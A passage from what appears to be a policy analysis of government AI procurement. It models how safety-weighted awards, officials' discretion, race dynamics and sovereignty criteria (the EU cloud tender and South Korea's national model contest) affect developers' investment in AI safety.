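Such awards can matter even to a large company, which should still spend $5 million to gain $5.64 million, however much it earns elsewhere. Its revenue becomes important when safety work affects its other customers. Suppose one more point of safety means releasing a model a day later, and the delay costs the developer 10% of a day's revenue in lost profit. For a developer with annual sales of $10 billion, the delay costs $2.7 million, which the baseline prize would cover, but with sales of $50 billion it costs $13.7 million, which is more than the prize. As developers grow, a fixed award therefore becomes less likely to justify safety work that delays a release,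 but it can still pay for work that doesn't affect the release date, such as running more tests in parallel.

Winning can also be worth more than the contract. Banks and hospitals might take a government's choice as a sign that a model is safe. The winner may get access that its rivals lack, such as staff with security clearances and a working system on classified networks. Contractors may buy the same model so that their work fits with the agency's. To bring the gain from a $200 million contract back up to the baseline of $200 million, these benefits would have to add $160 million of profit, or $800 million of extra sales at a 20% margin. That is 4% of two years' revenue for the developer with sales of $10 billion and 0.8% for the one with $50 billion.

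The indirect value can therefore grow as the developer grows, unlike the contract's value. But it counts towards *W* only if the loser misses out on it. If four developers get the same award on the same terms, their reputations all get the same boost, which adds nothing to *W*. Customers also have to know that the winner won on safety, so an agency might add more to the prize by publishing its safety results than by adding a few million dollars to the contract. Nobody knows how strongly other customers would respond.

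There is at least a theoretical reason to expect some response. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. The businesses bear the cost when the model goes wrong. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over its fee. The businesses then decide how much safety training to add themselves, and compete for customers.

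Competition generally makes the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's joint profits. The supplier may invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. Suppose the supplier could make its model safer for $6 million, which would save ten businesses $1 million each, and could capture 40% of those savings through its fees. It would gain only $4 million, so it wouldn't make the improvement, even though the total savings would be $10 million.

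Government agencies are in much the same position as those businesses, and an award that pays extra for safety could fill some of the gap. Tsoy finds that subsidizing the supplier can raise total safety when the businesses have stopped investing themselves, and may help with the underpayment. This finding applies reasonably well to procurement, but only for everyday failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad legal advice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, where most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. The main model also has a single supplier, so it can't show how rival developers would respond to a ranking.

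### Safety work that the tests miss

So far a point of safety has meant a point on the agency's test. Developers also do safety work that no test measures, such as guarding a model against theft or looking for dangers nobody has thought to test for. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described what is now called the multitask problem. If someone divides effort between two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a stronger reward for the measured task can draw effort away from the other.

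Suppose Cedar adds *x* points of measured safety and *y* points of unmeasured safety. The same researchers do both, so more of one makes the other more expensive. Let the total cost be

*c* (*x*² + *y*² + *x y*) / 2,

with *c* at $0.5 million as before. Cedar has its own reasons to care about the unmeasured work, perhaps the fear of a scandal, and they make each point worth $4 million to it. Without a prize, it does 8 points of unmeasured work and no measured work. When the baseline prize makes a measured point worth $5.64 million, Cedar does 9.7 points of measured work and cuts the unmeasured work to 3.1.

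The agency sees the 9.7-point gain in measured work but not the 4.9-point loss in unmeasured work. If a point of unmeasured work prevents more than twice as much harm as a point of measured work, the prize has increased harm overall. A bigger prize would do more damage, and at about $284 million Cedar would drop the unmeasured work altogether.

The outcome depends on how the two kinds of work affect each other. If better logging helps Cedar both pass the tests and catch thieves, rewarding the first will encourage the second. But if the two kinds of work compete for the same people, Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests a weaker reward for the measured task, which is an argument against making the prize as large as the budget allows.

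An agency can also make the measure harder to game. It could publish a long list of behaviours in advance, then randomly choose which ones to score after the offers are in. Developers would know the rules but could not rely on preparing for only a few tests. For work that tests can't measure, such as protection against theft, the agency could set a minimum standard and send auditors to check that developers meet it.

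### Competing against a prize for speed

Developers competing for a safety award would also be competing to lead the commercial market, and that contest may reward speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much this matters. In its model, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Each developer counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds.

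Gan asks how much safer one more month would have to make things before a developer accepted the delay. The answer is the reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) given by

*N r* + *κ* (*N* − 1) *π*.

Suppose there are three developers (*N* = 3), the monthly discount rate *r* is 0.25%, and the prize's share of the industry's value, *π*, is one half. Suppose also that *κ*, which measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, is 0.075. A developer would then accept a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. A rule that bound all three developers and maximised their joint payoff would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.25 points.

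| | Share of computing power on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same three, with no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75% from another group's worked example and chose *κ* so that the racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability. With a starting risk of 25%, the contest for the prize explains much less of the difference between racing and a common rule. Below a starting risk of about 12%, no value of *κ* fits the assumed speed.

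The model is still useful for judging how large a safety award would have to be. At Gan's value of *κ*, arriving a month early adds about 1.7 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. If that prize were worth $100 billion, a month would be worth about $1.7 billion and a day about $55 million. The baseline award pays $5.64 million for a point of safety, which wouldn't cover the loss if gaining that point delayed the developer by even one day.

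Gan also tests requiring every developer to spend more of its computing power on safety. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the developers race faster and raise the share they spend on capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, whereas a common rule on speed with the same safety share would cut it to 4%. Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026. The audits may reduce risk, but each company still gains as much from going faster.

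An award based on safety would probably have the same limit. It might pay for safer models while leaving the reward for speed unchanged, and it would increase that reward if it gave extra marks for early delivery. A public criterion has an advantage over a single company's promise because it applies to every bidder. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down alone, the industry's risk falls only 27% as much as it would if all three followed the same rule. But a contract influences only the developers that want it. The model also doesn't test a safety prize directly, because its developers can't choose their own safety effort.

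There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more at once, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

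Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it. Those who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

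An agency could infer from this that a developer well behind on capability may cut corners on safety, and that a ranking that rewards capability could make matters worse. I wouldn't put much weight on that inference, because the players were individuals in a short game, nobody paid them for being safe, and the researchers did not set out to test the finding about falling behind.

Earlier theoretical work gives some support for using rewards. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for safe developers with punishments for unsafe ones. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the paper's formulas imply that when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, society would prefer safe development but unsafe developers tend to take over. Below 33%, society does better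 with the faster approach. Punishment can help within the range, but it holds back useful work when the risk is lower than regulators think. In several of the paper's scenarios, rewards encourage safe choices without this drawback.

That is a point in favour of awards, since governments don't know how large the risk is. However, the rewards that Han and colleagues study come from other safe developers, which slow themselves down to help a competitor go faster. A government would pay money, which helps a developer go faster only if a lack of money was holding it back.

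### When the safer developer gets the help

An award also gives the winner more resources for the next round. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that giving those resources to the more careful developer can have bad results.

In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. A developer counts as more safety-conscious if it believes safety is harder to achieve. The researchers then cut the price of computing power for one developer, typically by half, and calculate how both respond.

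Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. The subsidy puts the careful developer ahead, so the rival cuts its safety spending to keep up, and the careful developer may not add enough safety to offset the cut. If the careful developer is much more safety-conscious, helping it is typically better than helping its rival, at least when only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A very large subsidy to any one developer also makes a disaster less likely, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. These patterns come from numerical solutions, not proofs.

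A developer has to earn a ranked award by doing well on safety, so the prize can encourage all the bidders before anyone wins it. The subsidy in the model goes to a developer based on what it believes, regardless of how safe its system turns out to be. Unlike the subsidy, cash wouldn't lower the price of computing power, so in this model a cash award that didn't depend on safety would leave both developers' choices unchanged.

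The warning applies most directly to a government that picks a developer because of its reputation for being careful, then gives it cheap access to public computing power. If the developer is only slightly more careful than its rivals, the government would do better to offer the same computing power as a prize and make the developer compete for it again in the next round.

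## Deciding how much discretion to allow

The prize calculations assumed that officials always follow the ranking, but in most purchases they don't have to. The selecting official may disagree with the evaluators, give credit for a quality that has no published weight, or mark a developer down for something nobody planned to score. A discretionary adjustment is any change to or departure from the ranking that the published scoring rule does not require.

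These adjustments usually weaken the incentive to invest in safety, because they make the award depend less on it. Small adjustments weaken the incentive only slightly. An adjustment can even strengthen the incentive if it rewards real safety that the tests miss, or reverse it if it treats safeguards as a defect.

### What an adjustment does to the value of a point

In the baseline, two equal developers compete for $200 million on safety alone. Test error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and each developer adds 11.3 points. The table adds one kind of adjustment at a time, with amounts in millions of dollars.

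| | Value of one more point | Points each developer adds | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.64 | 11.3 | 31.8 |
| Unpredictable adjustment to each score, standard deviation 10 | 3.99 | 8.0 | 15.9 |
| Known 20-point advantage for one developer | 2.08 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 30% chance that officials ignore the ranking | 3.95 | 7.9 | 15.6 |
| Half a point off for each point of safeguards | 2.82 | 5.6 | 8.0 |

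An unpredictable adjustment works like extra test error. Together, the adjustment and the test error give each score a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 points, so one more point of safety raises the chance of winning by 2.0 percentage points instead of 2.8. Even if the official is unbiased, both developers spend half as much because neither can predict what the official will add or subtract.

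A known advantage of *d* points multiplies the value of a safety point by

e^(−*d*²/(4*s*²)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the test error. With *d* = 20 and *s* = 10, that is 0.37, the same loss as when one developer starts 20 points ahead. The favoured developer wins 92% of the time. But a five-point advantage multiplies the value by 0.94, and both developers still add 10.6 points.

In this model, announcing the adjustments before developers invest doesn't change how many points developers add on average. If officials draw the two adjustments at random, as in the unpredictable case, and announce them at the start, developers add close to 11.3 points when the adjustments nearly cancel out and far fewer when they don't, and the average is still 8.0. Knowing who has already received an adjustment doesn't help developers, who need to know what they can do to earn one.

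The favoured developer also gains far more from its advantage than from any safety work. The 20 points raise its expected profit from $68 million to $180 million, so it would pay up to $112 million for them. A point from the official affects the ranking as much as a point for safety, so a developer will choose lobbying if it can gain a point that way for $1 million and its next point of safety costs $6 million.

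If officials have a probability *p* of ignoring the ranking and choosing on grounds unrelated to safety, the expected reward for a safety point falls to 1 − *p* times its former value. Developers respond to the probability they perceive, so a few well-known cases in which officials overrode a ranking could lower safety spending in later competitions, even those in which officials follow the ranking.

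The last row of the table covers an official who dislikes safeguards and deducts *k* points for every point of safety that comes from refusals, filters or monitoring. This multiplies the reward for each point of safeguards by 1 − *k*, so the reward is zero at *k* = 1 and becomes a penalty above that. If *k* is 1.2, each extra point of safeguards reduces a developer's expected winnings by $1.13 million, and the developer would do better to remove some.

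An evaluator can cancel the credit for a safeguard without announcing a penalty. If safety has 30% of the weight and the rest of the offer has 70%, an extra mark for safety adds 0.3 points to the total. An evaluator who takes more than 0.43 marks off the rest of the offer because the same safeguard makes the model less convenient cancels that gain.

### Five points for "strategic value"

In the cyber-defence purchase, which weighted capability at 45%, safety at 30% and price at 25%, A scored 77.9, B 82.05 and C 80.2. If the selecting official gave A five extra points for "strategic value", a quality the call for offers never mentioned, A would win with 82.9.

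On a 100-point scale with safety weighted at 30%, the five-point bonus offsets 16.7 points of safety (5 ÷ 0.3). Without the bonus, A would have had to raise its safety mark from 55 to 69 to win. The bonus also raises A's total as much as cutting its bid from $15 million to $12 million would.

B could have retaken the lead with three more points of safety if it had known about the bonus in time. C already has a safety mark of 92 and would need 101 to catch A, so no amount of safety work could win it the contract. If safety had only 10% of the weight, the five-point bonus would offset 50 points of safety.

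### The case for letting officials adjust

An official may know things about a developer's safety that no test shows. A site visit might reveal that staff can copy a model's weights (the files that make up the model) onto a laptop, or a developer might have handled a past incident unusually well. Ignoring this knowledge would make the award less accurate and reward developers for neglecting everything outside the tests.

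In the earlier calculation, for example, the baseline prize led Cedar to do 9.7 points of measured safety work and cut its unmeasured work from 8 points to 3.1. If the official can recognise unmeasured work well enough to add a third of a point for each point of it, Cedar does 7.2 points of measured work and 8.2 of unmeasured work. Even if the official's judgment also adds random error with a standard deviation of five points, Cedar does 5.9 points of measured work and 8.4 of unmeasured work. This increase in unmeasured work is the best argument for discretion, but it happens only if Cedar expects the official to notice and reward that work.

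A scoring rule can also miss recent events. A ranking based on the previous month's tests would not have reflected Grok's praise of Hitler just before the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract. An official with discretion could have reconsidered the choice. The department had plenty of discretion and went ahead with the award, so allowing officials to respond to bad news doesn't guarantee that they will.

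Adjustments can also serve as the handicaps that Lazear and Rosen suggested for uneven competitions. If one developer starts 20 points ahead, a 10-point handicap raises each developer's effort from 4.2 points to 8.8, and a 20-point handicap restores the full 11.3. The handicap should offset an advantage in something other than safety, such as having the incumbent's software already installed. If the leader is ahead because it is safer, a handicap penalizes its earlier investment in safety, and developers who expect the same treatment will avoid getting too far ahead.

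In 1991, the economist Margaret Meyer gave a different reason for deliberate bias. She studied an employer who repeatedly sees which of two workers did better, but not by how much. The employer can learn more by tilting the final contest towards the worker who is already ahead, because an upset would then be strong evidence that the other worker is better. An agency that re-tests developers every year might use the same idea, though it would give up some of the developers' effort that year in exchange for information.

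Under fixed rules, suppliers also know exactly what they can get away with. *Public Procurement in Law and Practice* (Bosio, Djankov and colleagues, 2022) models this with an official and two suppliers, an insider who can bribe the official and an outsider who can't. Before bidding, the insider can cut its costs by lowering its quality. Everyone involved can see the drop in quality, but nobody could prove it in court.

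Under the fixed rule, the lower bidder wins and receives the amount the other supplier bid. Under discretion, the official can exclude a supplier for poor quality, or falsely cite poor quality to exclude one in return for a bribe. In this illustration, good quality is worth $24 million to the government and poor quality $16 million. The outsider's costs are $10 million, and the insider's are $11 million with good quality and $9 million with poor quality. The government will pay at most $14 million. The model then gives these results, in millions of dollars.

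| | Winner | Value to the government | Price | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Insider, poor quality | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Discretion, official who resists bribes | Outsider, good quality | 24 | 11 | 13 |
| Discretion, official who takes bribes but still cares about quality | Insider, good quality | 24 | 14 | 10 |
| Discretion, official who cares mostly about bribes | Insider, poor quality | 16 | 14 | 2 |

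The official who resists bribes gets the best result without excluding anyone. The insider keeps its quality up because it knows the official would otherwise exclude it. A developer might likewise work on unmeasured safety because it fears what a well-informed official would think if it didn't.

However, the fixed rule in this model is based only on price. A ranking that included good safety tests would detect some of the drop in quality, so it would do better than the table's first row, and discretion would add less.

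### Favouritism and honest disagreement

Discretion can also lead to the outcome in the worst row of that table. In another 1991 paper, on favouritism in auctions, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled an official who assesses the quality of bids and may be colluding with one of the bidders. Since the government can't check the assessment, it may do better to give quality less weight. For a government that wants safer AI, that remedy would have a serious drawback, because it would reduce the reward for safety. Tests that outsiders can repeat are a better protection, because they let the government keep a high weight on safety without trusting one person's opinion.

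Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel studied a similar problem inside firms in 1996. When pay depends on supervisors' opinions, supervisors can reward the people they like, and hard work becomes a less reliable way to earn more. Firms can respond by giving those opinions less influence over pay, but this has a drawback because supervisors value their authority. Officials who choose contractors might similarly dislike a formula that replaces their judgment with arithmetic.

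An honest official can also weaken the incentive. A military commander who thinks a model's refusals put soldiers at risk may deduct points for those refusals. Anti-corruption rules wouldn't prevent this, because the commander is doing what the agency wants. But the safeguards may mostly protect people outside the agency, for example by preventing someone from using a stolen or jailbroken model to attack a hospital. So officials' loyalty to their agencies isn't evidence that they will give safety its full value.

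### What happened when officials got more freedom

Many governments require strict procedures only for contracts above a certain value. Economists can therefore compare contracts above and below that threshold, or see what changes when a government moves it. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) does this for US federal contracts, and *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) does it for Hungarian ones. The two main studies of Italian public works are *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2016) and *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018).

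| Contracts | Source of extra discretion | Result of more discretion |
|---|---|---|
| US federal contracts of $100,000 to $150,000 | Simplified buying covered them from 2011 | Cost overruns 32% lower, delays 7% lower, terminations 7.5% lower |
| Hungarian contracts other than construction, below 25 million forint (about $90,000) | A 2011 reform let officials choose whom to invite | Prices 6–8% higher, winning firms 10–12% less productive |
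| Italian public works near a value limit | Officials could choose whom to invite below the limit | The same firm won repeatedly more often, with little change in most measures of performance |
| Italian municipal works, 2009–2013 | A reform widened officials' freedom to negotiate | More awards to firms with a local politician as manager or shareholder, and less productive winners |

The American results are the most favourable to discretion. Officials could work from informal quotations for contracts below the limit, but had to write an evaluation plan, score formal proposals and prepare for protests for those above it. Carril compared contracts that became eligible for the simpler method with contracts of other sizes, before and after the change. An index of five performance measures rose by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is small, although overruns fell by an average of $2,800 per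 contract.

The index mostly covers how smoothly a contract ran, so Carril checked it against 390 federal IT projects that agencies' chief information officers had rated. Contracts for the better-rated projects also scored better on the index. This is useful support for the index, but a chief information officer's rating of a computer system covers matters such as how often it is available, and wouldn't measure how well it resists misuse.

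Carril also estimates that strict rules cost the government and the contractor an average of $12,800 per contract in extra work. That is about a tenth of the price of a $130,000 contract, but even a hundred times that amount would be less than 1% of a $200 million award. Avoiding this extra work is one of the main practical arguments for discretion in small purchases, but it is a much weaker argument for the largest AI contracts.

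In Hungary, buyers used their freedom less well. After the reform, a large cluster of contracts appeared just under the 25 million forint limit, where there had been none before, because officials had started setting contract values to avoid open auctions. Winners below the limit were 32% less productive than those above it, but Szucs attributes much of that gap to which contracts officials moved there. After separating out this effect, he still found that discretion led to higher prices and less productive winners. When a politically connected firm took part, officials gave up 25 percentage points more of the contract's value to gain discretion. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2024), likewise concludes that discretion raised prices and benefited firms connected to the governing party.

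Carril puts the ideal US limit at $345,000, far above the roughly $21,000 Szucs gives for Hungary. Part of the gap may come from what each study measured. The American study doesn't test whether contracts were too expensive from the start, which they can be even without overruns. The rest probably reflects differences between the two countries' officials. Carril estimates that officials who share their agency's goals handle more than 82% of the American purchases.

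The Italian studies disagree less than they seem to. Coviello and colleagues compared public works contracts valued just above and just below a limit, leaving out road works because officials appeared to be manipulating the contract values. In a VoxEU column, they explain that firms that won repeatedly finished their current work faster. They read this as a sign that buyers were rehiring good contractors and not merely friends.

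Baltrunaite and colleagues studied which firms won contracts after a reform raised a limit from €500,000 to €1 million. Both findings could be true, because a buyer could give more work to politicians' firms and still get it done on time. But one study measures productivity before the contract and the other measures punctuality during it, and neither shows whether the public got better value.

Bosio and colleagues compared 187 countries by asking more than 1,200 lawyers, contractors and officials how their country would buy $2.5 million of road resurfacing. Overall, stricter laws were not associated with better results. In countries with less education, which the researchers used as a sign of weaker public administration, quality was higher under stricter laws. In the other countries, it was slightly lower, if anything. This fits the model of the insider and the outsider, but the difference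 between the two groups is not statistically significant.

The survey also covered what officials do in practice. Strict practice correlated strongly with respondents' own ratings of quality (0.53) and integrity (0.55), but only weakly with two outside measures of road quality (0.14 and 0.11). Some of the strong correlation may therefore reflect respondents' general opinion of their government. Richer countries tended to have looser laws and stricter practice, so their officials often followed careful procedures that no law required.

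In *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes in Europe*, Hoekman and Tas (2024) found that limits on discretion were associated with higher contract prices across 33 European countries, whereas the opposite happened in Hungary. This is a correlation across countries, and one country's experience can easily differ from it.

None of these studies measures spending on AI safety, or any supplier's investment before bidding. They cover purchases such as roads and office supplies, and most of the contracts were worth less than a thousandth of a $200 million award. The good results also may not carry over to AI. Italian buyers could see whether a contractor had finished its last job on time, so they could use their freedom to rehire the good ones. A labour ministry can't judge safeguards against serious misuse this way because everyday work, like the free trials, hardly ever tests them. Experience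 would therefore do less to improve its officials' judgment of those safeguards.

### Limits that keep most of the incentive

An agency can keep some discretion without losing much safety investment, and it loses the least by allowing discretion only in near-ties. Suppose officials in the baseline competition must follow the ranking unless the two scores are within five points of each other, in which case they may choose either developer. They then have a free choice in about 28% of competitions, but each developer still adds 10.6 points, only 6% less than without this discretion. If officials instead ignored the ranking in a random 28% of competitions, effort would fall by 28%.

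The difference arises because a developer can still gain by moving beyond the near-tie. An extra point might move it from five points behind into the range where officials may choose it, or from that range to a clear win. When officials might ignore any ranking, no lead guarantees a win. The 10.6 figure also holds if officials always choose the same developer in a near-tie, because that amounts to giving that developer a five-point advantage.

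The range of score differences that officials may treat as ties must be narrow. The usual 95% margin of error on the gap between two scores would be about 28 points here. If officials decided on other grounds whenever the gap fell within that margin, they would have a free choice 95% of the time, and each developer would add only 1.7 points. An agency with noisy tests should pay for more runs before it adopts a range that wide, even though treating small differences as ties is fair to the losers.

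A cap limits adjustments however close the contest is. In the cyber-defence purchase, a cap of two points on any change to the gap between offers would let the official choose C over B, which led by 1.85 points, but not A, which trailed by 4.15. At a 30% weight, two points of the total equal 6.7 points of safety, and the agency should publish that conversion so that officials and bidders know how much the cap allows. Agencies that don't use numerical weights could permit adjustments only between offers with the same overall safety rating.

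The call for offers should list the grounds for an adjustment and the evidence that would earn one. "Strategic value" is too vague for a developer to act on. If the call instead offers "up to two points for independently verified protection against theft of model weights", developers know what to do and roughly how much it could add to their score. This also extends the reward to unmeasured safety, which was the best reason for allowing discretion. The list can also rule out deductions for safeguards that the call didn't identify as failures, so that *k* stays at zero.

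Officials who make an adjustment should have to explain it in writing, stating its size and how much safety it offset. An official who wants to give A five points would have to sign a statement that its strategic value outweighs 16.7 points of safety. Some officials will sign, and they may be right. But the agency's leaders and auditors could use the explanations to look for patterns across awards, such as a developer that wins every near-tie. Losing developers would also learn whether more safety could have changed the result. Publishing the explanations matters most for other transaction agreements, which losing bidders can rarely challenge.

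If an official discovers after scoring that a developer hid a serious incident, the case should be decided under a threshold, with a stated standard and a chance for the developer to respond. Applying the cap would be absurd, because the incident would be weighed with price and convenience within a two-point limit. Officials also shouldn't use such a case as a pretext to widen their discretion over everything else. Excluding a supplier as a security risk needs a separate legal process.

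Officials may also try to escape the limits. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that Italian administrations led by appointed officials set contract values just below the limits that would have restricted their discretion, while those led by elected officials did not. A US agency that dislikes its own cap on adjustments could avoid it without disguising a contract's value, by buying the same model as an add-on to existing software or through another form of award that has no ranking to adjust. The agency should therefore apply its limits to every purchase of a general-purpose model above a certain size, whatever the form of contract.

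## Scoring national security and technological independence

In the cyber-defence purchase, five unannounced points for "strategic value" would have given A the contract. Such points can reflect a reasonable fear that a foreign government could read a ministry's data or switch off a system its staff rely on. If the ministry states this fear in the call for offers, developers can respond or object. The ministry can give independence from foreign suppliers a weight in the scoring, admit only developers that meet an independence rule, or declare the purchase too sensitive for ordinary competition.

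### The European Commission's cloud tender

In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply the EU's institutions with cloud services, meaning rented computing power, storage and software. It planned to choose up to four providers for six years, according to the Commission's *The Commission moves forward on cloud sovereignty* (2025). It scored bidders partly on AI, although it wasn't choosing an AI developer, and has encouraged other public bodies to reuse its method.

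The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) sets eight objectives and this formula:

sovereignty score = the sum, over all eight objectives, of (marks earned ÷ marks available) × weight.

The table applies it to an invented bidder with European owners and staff that buys much of its hardware and software abroad.

| Objective | Examples of what earns marks | Weight | Share of marks earned | Contribution |
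|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | EU control, financing and jobs | 15% | 80% | 12 |
| Legal | Little exposure to foreign law | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| Data and AI | Customer holds the encryption keys; AI trained under EU control | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Operational | EU staff can run the service alone | 15% | 80% | 12 |
| Supply chain | EU-made hardware and software | 20% | 50% | 10 |
| Technology | Open standards and open-source code | 15% | 60% | 9 |
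| Security and compliance | Certifications, breach reports, audits | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Environment | Energy use and recycling | 5% | 80% | 4 |
| Total | | 100% | | **69** |

Earning 70% of the supply-chain marks instead of 50% would add four points to this bidder's score, while the same improvement on legal protection would add only two. The Commission says it chose these weights because other parts of the tender already contained safeguards on law and security.

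The score counts only for bidders that pass a threshold. Evaluators also assign each bidder a level on each objective, from 0 (companies outside the EU have exclusive control) to 4 (the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies). The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* explains that a bidder's overall level is its lowest on any objective, and that this tender required level 2. With level 1 on supply chain, the invented bidder would be excluded despite its 69 points, while a rival with 55 points and level 2 on every objective would remain eligible.

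The Commission named four winners in April 2026, for contracts worth up to €180 million in total. Groups led by Post Telecom, STACKIT and Scaleway reached level 3. A fourth group, led by Proximus, reached level 2 with services that include Google Cloud technology run by European companies. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) gives these levels but no sovereignty scores. The framework makes the sovereignty score part of a bidder's quality score but does not give its weight. The two documents therefore do not show whether this weight, as opposed to the threshold, changed who won.

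Publishing the criteria showed companies what to aim for. Within weeks, a manager at the cloud firm Safespring had scored his own company against them in Melin's *The EU just defined Sovereign Cloud, here is our score* (2025). But the Commission relied heavily on bidders' own declarations. Evaluators had to work through 43 questions, many of them repeated for each technical layer of the service. The Commission acknowledges in its guidance that checking the declarations took significant effort, and it wants more standardised questions and evidence next time.

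An agency could use this structure to combine a threshold and a weight for safety, but copying its content would do little to make AI safer. The security objective rewards prompt breach reports and independent audits, which are good practices, but it carries only 10% of the score. The AI criteria cover who controls the model and where its developer trained it, but not whether it resists misuse, so a poorly safeguarded European model could outscore a well-safeguarded American one.

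### South Korea's contest to build national models

South Korea is holding a contest to choose which AI developers to support with government computing power. Its Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in June 2025, aiming for models that perform about 95% as well as the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Five teams started, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI.

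The ministry gives 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert panel's assessment and 25 for users' ratings. It also requires technological independence. Weekly Kyunghyang's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은* quotes the call for applications, which asked for a Korean model that its developer had designed and trained from scratch and that had no licensing issues with other companies' models. The call ruled out fine-tuned foreign models.

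In January 2026 Naver Cloud finished in the top four on points, which should have been enough to advance, but the ministry removed it. Naver's model used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into a form a model can process, from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, and kept the weights as Alibaba had trained them. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that developers could use open-source designs only if they reset the weights and did the training themselves. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* describes the fault as fine-tuning overseas models, but several Korean reports cite the encoder.

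Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a small part. According to 박 (2026), in *1차 평가 네이버 탈락 '이변'…2차선 '독자성' 더 따진다*, the ministry disregarded this reply because it arrived after the evaluation had begun. Reviewers had also criticised Upstage for failing to credit open-source work, and had made similar comments about SK Telecom. Those complaints affected only the two teams' scores, while Naver lost its place over the same concern. The ministry may have been right that importing trained weights is more serious than failing to cite a source. But the quoted definition doesn't say how much of a model a developer may borrow, and officials promised more specific guidelines for the next round.

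NC AI was eliminated in the same round because of its score, leaving three teams where the ministry had planned four. The ministry opened the vacant place to new and eliminated applicants. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) reported that Naver and NC AI both declined. The start-up Motif Technologies eventually took the place.

*독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) gives the detailed results of the second round, which ended in August. They show that safety could have had only a small effect on the outcome.

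| Part of the score | Points available | Average of the four teams | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| International capability index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| Korean benchmark, covering seven fields | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

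Safety and reliability are two of the seven fields in the Korean benchmark. If the fields count equally, safety is worth about 2.1 points out of 100. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports that SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points, Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8. Motif was eliminated 3.2 points behind LG, so even going from zero to full marks on safety would not have closed the gap. In practice the possible gains were smaller still, since the best team on the whole seven-field benchmark beat the average by only 0.35 points.

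The expert panel may also have given some credit for safety. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. But the panel's published headings are strategy and technology, results and plans, and wider impact, so a team couldn't know how much another safety test would raise its score.

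The ministry at first withheld individual scores. Two days later, after a controversy over "blind evaluation" (Money Today, *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, 2026), it released the leaders in each category, and a week after that it released the totals. Motif had the highest capability score of the four and filed an objection. Officials replied that the participants had agreed in advance to the greater weight on practical use (서, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*, 2026).

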